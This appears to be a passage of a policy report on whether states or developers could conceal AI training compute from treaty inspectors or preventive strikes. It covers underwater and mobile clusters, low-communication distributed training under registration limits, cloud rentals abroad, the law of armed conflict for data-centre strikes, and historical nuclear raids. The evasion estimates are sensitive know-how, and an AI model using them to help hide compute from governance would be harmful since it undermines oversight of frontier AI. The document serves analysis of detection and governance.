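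The cluster would also need constant repairs. While Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At that rate, a container with 850 chips would have a failure every two and a half days, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Technicians and spare parts would have to travel with the containers.

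A mobile missile launcher loses little by moving because it only has to work for the few minutes of a launch, whereas a training cluster has to work for months. Suppose each move puts a cluster out of action for a day, and an attacker needs two days to strike after a sighting. A cluster that moved every ten days would lose a tenth of its working time and would usually still be there when the strike arrived. One that moved every three days would escape, but it would lose a third of its working time. Containerized clusters are therefore a greater problem for an attacker trying to stop a rival from running a finished model than for one trying to stop it from training a new one.

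### Data centres under the sea

Companies have put servers on the seabed because cold water cools them cheaply. In Microsoft's Project Natick, a steel capsule containing 864 servers spent two years off Orkney, drawing 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

In their September study, Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. They estimated that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much as Natick, and would need 75 to 100 capsules covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

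Existing submarine cables can carry that much power, and seawater could absorb the heat. Maintenance is the main obstacle. Technicians on land fix many faults by replugging a connector or cleaning dust off an optical fibre, but they can't reach the hardware in a sealed capsule without raising it. A state could install many spare chips and connections beforehand, but the project would cost much more and take longer. Natick's low failure rate isn't very reassuring, because its capsule contained no graphics processors, the kind of chip that trains most AI models.

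Satellites would probably not detect the heat from an underwater cluster once it was running. Commercial capsules sit about 35 metres deep, and in most coastal waters, though not shallow, calm ones, currents would dilute the heat so much that the surface would warm by less than its natural temperature variation.

Microphones might do slightly better, because the transformers that power the chips hum at a steady pitch. Teague and colleagues think a sensor could pick this up from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away. A searching state would probably have to plant sensors inside the rival's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. It would also have to distinguish the hum from that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations, most likely by sending an underwater drone with sonar. The range is very uncertain because the estimate of the cluster's loudness could be off by 15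 decibels, which would change the range by a factor of ten in the study's simplest model.

The best time to detect an underwater cluster is during construction. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the shipyards that make pressure vessels. This monitoring would give no warning of a cluster that a state had finished before the monitoring began, though ships would probably have to keep returning to the site for repairs.

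Teague and colleagues conclude that a state hiding compute would be more likely to put it underground or in what looked like an ordinary industrial building than underwater. Analysts might find such a site more easily once it was running, but its construction would attract much less attention. They are judging relative difficulty and don't estimate the probability of either kind of site. If an attacker found an underwater cluster, it would probably not be hard to disable. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and establishing who was responsible has been much harder than causing the damage.

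### Training across many sites

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different parts of the data. After each step they average their corrections, which contain about one number per model parameter. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each exchange is 144 gigabytes. A data-centre connection of 400 gigabits per second can transfer that in about three seconds, while a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than three hours for every step.

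Researchers have reduced this traffic with a family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites compress their changes, exchange them and average them. Compressing the changes by a factor of 150 would cut the three-hour transfer to less than a minute and a half, and newer versions of DiLoCo let the chips keep working during the transfer.

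The method wastes some computing. Between exchanges the copies drift apart, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so a developer may end up training a small model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates these losses with a formula:

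quality-adjusted compute = raw compute × *η* × *χ*

The result is the amount of compute an efficient run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model. The factor *η* covers losses from distribution, and *χ* covers losses from training a model of the wrong size. Both lie between 0 and 1. Infrequent exchanges reduce *η* by 2 to 10 per cent, and compression reduces it by about 1 per cent, but drift between copies can reduce it by up to 85 per cent when there are many sites.

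In Rahman's simulation of a run on the scale of GPT-4, *η* is about 0.26 and *χ* about 0.37. The network performs roughly 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to produce a model that a single efficient site could have trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so nine tenths of the computing is wasted.

Real distributed runs are still much smaller. By 2025, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The largest published DiLoCo run as of May 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model of 72.7 billion parameters, over the internet. The model matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. The run used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and about half the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training altogether.

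### MIRI's simulation and its new memory limit

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledged a loophole in the draft agreement's rule that countries must register any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A developer could spread a training run over many groups too small to require registration. The draft already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one group might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

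The April post summarized a report that MIRI published in full in May, as the paper by Rahman that contains the formula above. Rahman assumed that each site stayed under the limit and had only a home-quality internet connection, and that the developer was willing to train for up to two years. On those assumptions, exceeding MIRI's ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take less than $2 million of hardware. Exceeding the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the EU's AI Act would take about $31 million, and the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's AI safety law about $3.8 billion.

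Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". His figures support this less well than they support the claim about thresholds. After both adjustments, the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to only about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Rahman points out that developers often train small models for longer because they are cheaper to run afterwards, so *χ* penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily. But this run would overtrain its model about fiftyfold, which is well beyond moderate.

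The simulation also goes well beyond what anyone has tried. Rahman based its efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, but some of his simulated runs have 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B did somewhat better than the simulator had predicted, which is encouraging for the method but is weak evidence about training across thousands of sites. Rahman thinks the finding that developers could cross the thresholds is robust, but that the exact figures above 10<sup>26</sup> operations are very uncertain.

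MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its registration rule. Countries would also have to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an unregistered group could hold a large model under the old rule. The new limit reduces the largest model that would fit in an unregistered group from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and a developer would need roughly five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality.

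MIRI's two publications give different estimates of how much this would cost the developer. The April summary says the limit nearly doubles the cost, but the full report puts the increase at about 50 per cent for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The summary also refers to tens of thousands of sites, while the largest run in the full report uses fewer than 5,000. The later figures make secret distributed training look easier than MIRI first suggested, though a network of thousands of sites would still need many technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

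Rahman rates six ways of catching such a network. The last column of the table is not part of his assessment.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against a state | Could a foreign government use it without that state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Partly, by intercepting signals |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Partly, for chips it exports |
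| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Partly, by offering money or asylum |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | No |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | No |

None of these measures rates highly against a state, and most of the better ones require an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the size limit further if necessary, but that would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive. It also raises the possibility of asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Rahman considers this nearly useless because developers could easily disguise the traffic.

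A rival that fears a preventive attack rather than treaty inspections has no reason to keep each site below 16 H100s. It could use fewer, larger sites, still under the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable, and waste less computing. The attacker would then have to find dozens of sites instead of thousands. This is probably the most important case for preventive action, but Rahman's main scenarios concern a developer evading a treaty, and there is very little satellite evidence for sites of that size.

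Finding part of the network may not be enough, because newer versions of DiLoCo can keep training after losing some sites. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit all suspected sites in a coordinated operation. For the same reason, an attacker would want to hit them all at once, which would make the attack larger and harder to present as limited.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. One critic it cites goes further, arguing that AI is "just distributed computing" and that no government could realistically control it. The biggest distributed runs today are more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-5's, so neither claim describes the present.

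### Known buildings with unknown uses

Civilian and military customers often share commercial data centres. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives the examples of Ukraine's Delta battlefield system, which runs on a public cloud, and the American military's Maven Smart System, which AWS hosts. Nearly three weeks after Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, The Intercept (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the centres had served military customers, civilian ones or both.

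A data centre's use can also change without any visible sign. The same chips can answer users' questions one week and train a new model the next. Training does leave physical traces inside the building. It takes about three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text, because the chips must calculate how to adjust every parameter as well as produce an output.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from such traces, using routine readings of power, temperature and memory use from Nvidia chips. Their program classified 98.2 per cent of workloads correctly overall and caught 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguised cases. These results assume that tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings. A cloud company could use this method to check on its customers, but a foreign government would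 need the company's help or a way into its systems.

Developers might also divide a training run among several cloud accounts or companies so that no single job looked large. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think regulators could probably catch this if cloud companies kept records of each job, verified their customers and shared reports. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. They hope to slow evasion enough that an illicit run would take three years or more, by which time other developers would have moved ahead, but they don't expect to make evasion impossible.

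They describe international cooperation as the main difficulty. Cooperation would be especially hard to get if the developer were working for its own government, which could order the country's cloud companies not to report.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting lets a company use chips in a country where its own government has no control over the building. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Chinese technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to more than 30,000 H100s. When Tan wrote in May, American law allowed such rentals, even from data centres inside the United States. Washington has since tightened its limits on rentals abroad.

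The owner of a rented chip knows where it is and who is paying for it, though a customer can hide behind a shell company or split its work among several providers. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. American law also lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners overseas from American cloud companies. Rented compute may therefore be easier for the US government to monitor than chips inside China.

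Computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad is also easier to cut off. Washington might persuade or require the owner of a data centre in Japan to end a contract, whereas it is unlikely to bomb the site. Ending the contract would remove a useful source of information about Chinese AI work, and Tan warns that Washington can do this only once. The benefit might also be modest, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model, but Tan estimates that training a new one would take orders of magnitude more.

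### What an attacker must know under the law of armed conflict

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence, and a preventive attack would first have to be justified under those rules. The law of armed conflict separately governs how states fight, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies that law in detail to the strikes in the Gulf.

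"Dual-use" is not a legal category. An object is either civilian, in which case nobody may attack it, or a military objective. To count as a military objective it must meet two conditions:

- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

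A commercial data centre's status normally depends on what it is used for now or what its owner intends to use it for later, because it is not military by nature. The share of civilian customers does not affect this status. A data centre that devotes a small part of its work to planning military operations can be a lawful target even if the rest of its work is civilian, such as streaming films.

Preventive action depends mostly on how a site will be used in future, and the law sets a demanding standard for judging that. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the evidence must be good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. Worst-case assumptions are not enough, and neither is "mere capacity for conversion to military use". Almost any large AI data centre could train a dangerous model, so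 that ability alone would not make one a lawful target.

An attacker would have to know what a particular building was used for or what its owner firmly planned to use it for. It would have to assess each site and couldn't declare the rival's whole AI industry a target. The prevailing view is that, if in doubt, the attacker must presume the building is civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck Amazon's data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes.

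The information also has to be current. If a data centre trained a military model before a war and has since gone back to commercial work, the earlier training does not make it a target. This is a serious problem for a state acting on old intelligence, since a training run may last only a few months.

It is also unclear whether building a general-purpose AI system in a civilian laboratory counts as a contribution to military action. The United States counts industries whose revenue sustains a war as military objectives, but most states and commentators reject this view. On either view, the attacker must gain a military advantage, so fear that a rival would become economically or politically dominant would not justify bombing its laboratories.

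Even if a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a single military objective, so they don't count damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count that damage, and in its view an attacker might have to use a cyber operation against particular servers instead of a missile if that would achieve the same result. Under both views, civilian deaths and injuries count, including those caused indirectly when essential services fail.

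An attack on a military's data centre is harder to justify if the military keeps copies of its data elsewhere, because destroying one site gives the attacker only a small advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians, as Just Security explains. The same reasoning would apply to hidden compute. If the attacker expects its rival to continue the training run at undetected sites, it gains less by destroying the known ones and could lawfully cause less civilian harm in doing so.

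Lawyers disagree about the Gulf strikes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes, while Just Security's conclusion depends on how the data centres were used, which nobody has established publicly. Governments have also been willing to attack objects with important civilian uses. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin document the wide range of such objects that American aircraft struck in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and the lasting harm to people nearby.

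## What undiscovered compute can still accomplish

An attacker that destroys 99 per cent of a rival's chips leaves 2,000 if the rival started with 200,000, or 2 million if it started with 200 million. The rival would need about 20 years to train a leading model of 2025 on 2,000 chips, but only a week on 2 million. A government therefore learns little from the percentage of chips it has found unless it also has a good idea of the total.

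### Training time on the surviving chips

Residual compute, *R*, can be written as a short formula:

*R* = *C*(1 − *fd*)

*C* is the rival's total compute, *f* is the share the attacker has located, and *d* is the share of that located compute the attacker disables. A training run's duration is its total computation divided by the effective speed of the surviving compute, *R*. That speed is the number of surviving chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second.

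Suppose a rival has 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than China had at the end of 2025 if Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is right. Each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed for the arithmetic common in training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The rival wants to do a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Epoch's 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The attacker disables everything it has found, so *d* is 1.

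| Share of compute located | H100-equivalents left | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | 7 days |
| 90% | 200,000 | 72 days |
| 95% | 100,000 | 145 days |
| 99.5% | 10,000 | About 4 years |

Finding 95 per cent of the compute instead of 90 doubles the rival's training time, and going from 95 to 99.5 per cent multiplies it by a further ten. An attacker that found 90 per cent would gain about two months, while one that found 99.5 per cent would gain about four years, despite still missing a whole data centre.

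A run of this size takes about 40,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is the work one H100-equivalent does in a year. To make the run last at least a year, the attacker must leave the rival with no more than about 40,000 working chips. That is 2 per cent of this rival's stock, so the attacker has to find 98 per cent. Against a rival with 20 million chips, it would have to find 99.8 per cent. Because the stock of AI hardware is growing fast, an intelligence service that found the same percentage every year would miss more chips every year.

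Failing to disable a known site has the same effect as failing to find it. If the attacker finds all the chips but disables only 90 per cent, the rival again has 200,000 chips and finishes in 72 days. If the attacker finds 95 per cent and disables 90 per cent of those, 290,000 chips survive and the run takes 50 days.

The times in the table are optimistic for the rival in one respect. They assume the surviving chips work together as well as they would in one building, but chips at scattered sites usually can't.

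They also depend on the size of the run, and nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. A reader's comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a figure of 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations for the superintelligence in *AI 2027*, an earlier fictional scenario. That is 80 times the Grok 4 estimate. A rival with 200,000 surviving chips would need about 16 years to do that much computation, and even with all 2 million it would need 19 months. The figure comes from fiction, but it illustrates how the same hidden compute could be anything from alarming to almost irrelevant, depending on how much computation the dangerous model takes to train.

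### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. The European think tank CFG estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, and Scher and colleagues cite a trend of about the same rate in MIRI's draft agreement. Part of the improvement comes from better model designs, training objectives and data selection.

A gain of this size greatly changes the last row of the table. If the rival could apply each improvement as it appeared without losing earlier work, its 10,000 chips would match the original run in about 18 months instead of four years. In practice, developers can't change everything about a model halfway through training, so the rival might do better to wait 16 months for improved methods and then train for 11, finishing after 27 months. In either case, an attacker that had counted on four years would get roughly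 half that or less.

It is much less certain whether a hidden project would improve at that rate. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, one of the group's members imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips making 10- to 100-fold algorithmic progress over a decade, or 26 to 58 per cent a year. A threefold yearly gain would compound to about 59,000-fold over the same period.

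The threefold trend describes a whole industry with thousands of researchers and a rapidly growing supply of chips for experiments, while the lower guess, made in conversation, describes an isolated team after the United States and China have dismantled the supply chain for advanced chips. A government planning an attack would have to judge which situation its rival would be in, and that would depend on whether the rest of the world kept publishing its research.

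Another reader in the same discussion claimed, without giving a source, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that the improvements appear only in large training runs or take a lot of compute to discover. If he is roughly right, a hidden project would benefit much less from progress elsewhere than the industry-wide trend suggests, because it would have too few chips to use most of the new methods.

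### What the example leaves out

Before a large training run, developers do many smaller experiments to learn which methods work. If the rival used half its surviving chips for experiments, all the times in the table would double. It could avoid some of these experiments by copying published methods, but then it would be less likely to overtake anyone.

The formula also omits data and staff. Data is easy to copy, so an attack on buildings would probably leave the rival with most of it. Researchers are harder to replace. A team that went into hiding would lose contact with colleagues elsewhere and might struggle to recruit, and some members might refuse to go.

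The rival would also have to split its surviving hardware between running the finished model and training a successor. An attack might therefore leave the rival enough compute to complete a dangerous model but too little to use it widely.

The example also assumes that the rival restarts training from scratch, although it could resume from saved weights. If it had completed 80 per cent of the run before the attack, its 10,000 hidden chips could finish the rest in about 290 days. A rival that had already finished the run wouldn't need to train that model again. The number of chips that an attacker can safely miss therefore falls as the project advances, which gives an attacker a strong reason to act early.

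### The covert project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) attempts to estimate what a hidden project could achieve while the world was looking for it. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview about the scenario, the group gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

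Plan A restricts progress in algorithms but lets declared data centres keep growing. The forecasters chose this partly because of covert projects. A secret laboratory can copy a new algorithm, more easily because Plan A requires companies to publish their methods, but it can't copy chips. As the declared stock of chips grows, the hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total.

In the version that readers discussed, the forecasters' median estimate of 1.5 million diverted H100-equivalents does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project. In the scenario branch where China tries to cheat by hiding a project under a hydroelectric dam, they assume about 500,000. They estimate the world's total at about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development.

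A world total of 200 million is plausible. It requires the stock to have slightly more than doubled each year from the end of 2025, and sales have recently grown faster than that. The 500,000 is harder to assess. It is only a third of the forecasters' median for the amount diverted, but it is close to Epoch's central estimate of what smugglers had already taken into China by the end of 2025.

A project of that size would also be hard to conceal in one place. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would draw 500 megawatts, though chips of the late 2020s might need a little less than half of that. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. A dam could supply power without electricity bills, but the project would still have to remove the heat and keep the builders from revealing it.

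#### How fast it would go

A reader worked out from the branch that the covert project would produce superintelligence in about 2044. In 2043 it would reach what the forecasters call "top-expert-dominating AI", which the interview describes as like humans but cheaper and faster. The agreement takes full effect in 2030, and in the branch where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader was baffled that a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work when it could read almost everything the legal laboratories discovered.

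The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. The covert project has 500,000 chips, which is 0.5% of the 100 million that the rest of the world uses for AI research. The AI Futures Project did not dispute the reader's dates.

If progress were proportional to compute, the covert project would take 200 years to do a year's work, a much longer delay than the forecast. The forecasters must therefore expect extra compute to bring diminishing returns, or published research to help the project a great deal. They may also be comparing the covert project with a single leading company, which would have only part of the 100 million.

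The covert project's defeat in this branch seems to depend a good deal on its having only 500,000 chips, a third of what the median estimate would allow. If a two-hundredth of the compute makes the project about 14 times slower, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A project with the median 1.5 million chips would then be about 1.7 times as fast and would reach superintelligence in about eight years, around 2038, while the legal laboratories in Plan A wait until 2040. This rough calculation is less detailed than the forecasters' own model, and a larger project would also be easier to find.

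The chance of detection matters as much as speed. The scenario gives the covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. Because this figure combines two chances, it doesn't imply a 90 per cent chance of detection. A project with a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden, and a 20 per cent chance of being fast enough if it did, would have a 10 per cent chance overall. The forecasters say elsewhere that inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, though they are less sure of this than of what happens later. By 2040, they expect lie detectors and new ways of checking AI work without exposing secrets to make them very confident that no covert project exists.

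Searchers also have more time to find a slow project. If a project has a 15 per cent chance of being exposed each year, its chance of staying hidden is about 78 per cent over 18 months, 52 per cent over four years and 10 per cent over 14 years. An attack that leaves the rival with too little compute to finish quickly therefore makes the remaining compute more likely to be found before the project finishes, provided that the search continues.

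#### Objections to the estimate

The most common objection is that somebody might discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Under Plan A's openness rules, a covert project would probably learn of the method along with everyone else. One critic would rather restrict what researchers may publish, as governments have done with radar and nuclear weapons. Another reader pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would still learn of the method, and each could secretly run it.

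The forecasters accept that openness would help covert projects. They want regulators to steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as large collections of training exercises, software tailored to particular chips, and methods that work only at great scale. When a reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked about a secret team rushing to build a brain-like system, the respondent said that sudden leaps in design that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and saw no reason why Plan A would greatly increase the effort to find one.

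That argument is fair for any single year, but Plan A lasts ten, and the covert project doesn't have to make the discovery itself. A related objection is that the hidden chips, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could match at least 1.5 million human brains. This relies on one estimate that a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. But nobody has an algorithm that uses a chip as efficiently as the estimate assumes a brain uses its neurons, so the comparison helps show how bad a breakthrough would be and gives no reason to expect one.

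A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected to the conclusion that such a low chance of success would make cheating pointless. He argued that China might sign the deal and run a covert project anyway, because slowing America down would be worth it even if the project failed. But China would get that slowdown by signing honestly, and the covert project would add a small chance of victory and a larger chance of wrecking the deal. With a 10 per cent chance of success, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain from winning is more than nine times the loss from failing. A government that thought superintelligence would decide everything might well believe the gain was that large.

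Forethought, a research organisation, is more worried about declared compute than hidden compute. Plan A would place American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the other side's weapons, and chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other country. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if a violation took several days to detect, the cheating country could do much of the work in that time and copy out its weights and algorithms just before the data centres were destroyed. Hidden chips too few to train the model could then be enough to run and improve it.

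A supporter of dismantling the chip industry argued similarly that in a world with few chips and robots, a secret superintelligence would need to build factories before it could threaten anyone, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. Under Plan A, it might instead take over some of the huge existing data centres and robot factories. A member of the AI Futures Project thought hidden chips could also matter more in a world with few chips, because 100,000 of them might give a country a large advantage if nobody else had any, but would give it little while everyone else had hundreds of millions. He didn't think it was obvious which effect would be stronger.

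How much undiscovered compute can accomplish depends on the hidden project's goal. A country needs a reasonable share of the world's compute to keep up with declared competitors, but reaching a fixed level of ability that is dangerous in itself takes a set amount of compute, however much others have. A preventive attack reduces only the attacked country's compute, so the attacker would normally keep its own and could stay ahead of any projects that survived. Staying ahead might not help much if the attacker feared a rogue superintelligence rather than a stronger rival.

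### Chips that nobody can replace

Hidden compute shrinks as chips wear out, unless its owner can get new ones. The supporter of dismantling the industry believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and asked whether the forecasters had allowed for this. His figure is only an impression, but it helps show how much wear could matter.

Suppose that chips last five years on average and fail at a steady rate. About 82 per cent still work after one year, 37 per cent after five and 14 per cent after ten. If the covert project started with all 500,000 of its chips in 2030, about 68,000 would still work by 2040 and about 30,000 by 2044. Unless it could find replacements, the project would progress much more slowly in its later years than in its early ones.

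Wear also limits the total computing a hidden stock can do. With an average life of five years, 10,000 chips will perform 50,000 chip-years of work before the last one fails. The Grok 4 run needs about 40,000 chip-years, so a stock of fewer than about 8,000 chips could never finish it without better algorithms. The 500,000 chips in the scenario would perform 2.5 million chip-years, less than the 3.2 million needed for the run of 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations.

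Better algorithms can offset this. The table shows how long 10,000 hidden chips would take to match the Grok 4 run at the rates of improvement discussed above, assuming the rival can apply improvements during the run without restarting it.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years if no chips fail | Years if chips last five years on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Tenfold over a decade | 2.8 | 3.7 |
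| A hundredfold over a decade | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Threefold every year | 1.5 | 1.7 |

If algorithms did not improve, chip wear would almost double the delay. If they improved threefold each year, wear would add only about two months, because the rival would finish before many of its chips had failed. An attacker that relies on wear to hold back a hidden project therefore also needs algorithmic progress to be slow, or a way to slow it.

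The timing of chip failures also matters. If nearly all the chips worked for five years and then failed together, the rival could finish its four-year run before they failed. It could also make the chips last longer by running them more gently, keeping some switched off as spares, or taking working parts from broken servers, though each of these would slow the run. Repairs also bring in technicians who might reveal the project.

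Hidden compute may also shrink while the chips still work. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion suggested that officials who had approved the concealment would retire, and that their successors might disagree with it or reveal it. Owners might sell chips to a government programme that buys and destroys them, and intelligence agencies would accumulate clues over the years. For these reasons, he thought a long pause might end with much less untracked compute than it began with.

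All this assumes that the rival can't get new chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expected that analogue hardware might run the best current models on about 20 watts by 2030 to 2035. He was extrapolating from laboratory devices that nobody has yet produced at scale. If such hardware arrived, a covert project could bring in useful amounts of compute in a few vans, and the number of old chips it had left would no longer be a good measure of what it could do.

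More conventional supplies could also keep a hidden project going. At the assumed failure rate, a stock of 10,000 chips loses about 2,000 in its first year, and smugglers who have taken hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China could easily replace that many. A stock of 500,000 would need about 100,000 replacements a year. Export controls that let through a few thousand chips a year might therefore gradually shrink a large hidden project while leaving a small one fully supplied. The small project would also be harder to find.

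## Past attacks and sanctions that missed their targets

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from succeeding. But states have bombed nuclear programmes, hunted mobile missiles and restricted exports, often without knowing everything their rivals had.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) compares 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the programmes they hit. Wartime raids achieved less because they often missed, either through operational failures or because the attackers knew too little about where the critical targets were. This supports the view that missed sites matter, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a government at peace can wait until it understands one target well instead of bombing whatever it can find, as air forces do in war.

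The sample is also small. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer says there have arguably been only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear infrastructure: the wartime raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, and Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The evidence on peacetime attacks therefore depends heavily on the two Israeli raids, which had very different results.

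### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. It was easy to find because it stood at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and international inspectors monitored it. Knowing the reactor's location was not enough to end the danger.

Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium, which comes from plants that separate the easily split form of uranium from the rest. After losing the reactor, Iraq took the slower and more difficult uranium route. Braut-Hegghammer's Iraqi sources also indicate that Iraq never meant to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak, and wanted to gain experience there in case it later acquired a more suitable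 reactor that inspectors didn't monitor.

Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that the number of scientists and the funding at Tuwaitha increased tenfold after the raid, and that Iraq was working on the weapon itself by 1987. Braut-Hegghammer found the programme grossly inefficient but still concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the attack. The West Point political scientist Scott Silverstone cites the case as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which an operationally successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

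Historians still dispute whether the raid was worthwhile. Its defenders can point out that France never rebuilt the reactor, so Iraq lost both a possible source of plutonium and the experience of running it. Saddam Hussein, who was at war with Iran, might have started a weapons programme anyway. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, but the new sources make it fairly clear that the large secret effort came afterwards.

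Israel mainly lacked knowledge of what Iraq's leaders intended and how they would respond, which a better list of sites would not have provided. The raid also made later sites harder to identify, because Iraq hid the new programme.

### What bombers missed in 1991

Ten years later, a coalition led by the United States went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and its planners wanted to destroy that programme from the air. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an independent study commissioned by the U.S. Air Force after the war, found that the target list on the eve of the campaign contained two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later discovered more than twenty, and described sixteen of them as main facilities.

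The researchers had no access to Iraqi records and did not consider their work a definitive history. Counting sites also exaggerates the failure somewhat, because the coalition knew about and bombed Tuwaitha, which was far more important than most of the others. Even so, the Survey concluded that bombing had done little more than inconvenience Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon.

The planners missed some technology they had not expected. "U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program" (*The New York Times*, 1991) lists parts of the programme that were unknown before the war, including calutrons, machines that use large electromagnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then largely abandoned them. In September 1991 inspectors were still looking for calutron parts, and for machine tools that Iraqis had removed from buildings to hide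 them. According to a history on exportcontrols.info by one of the inspectors, Iraq's enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

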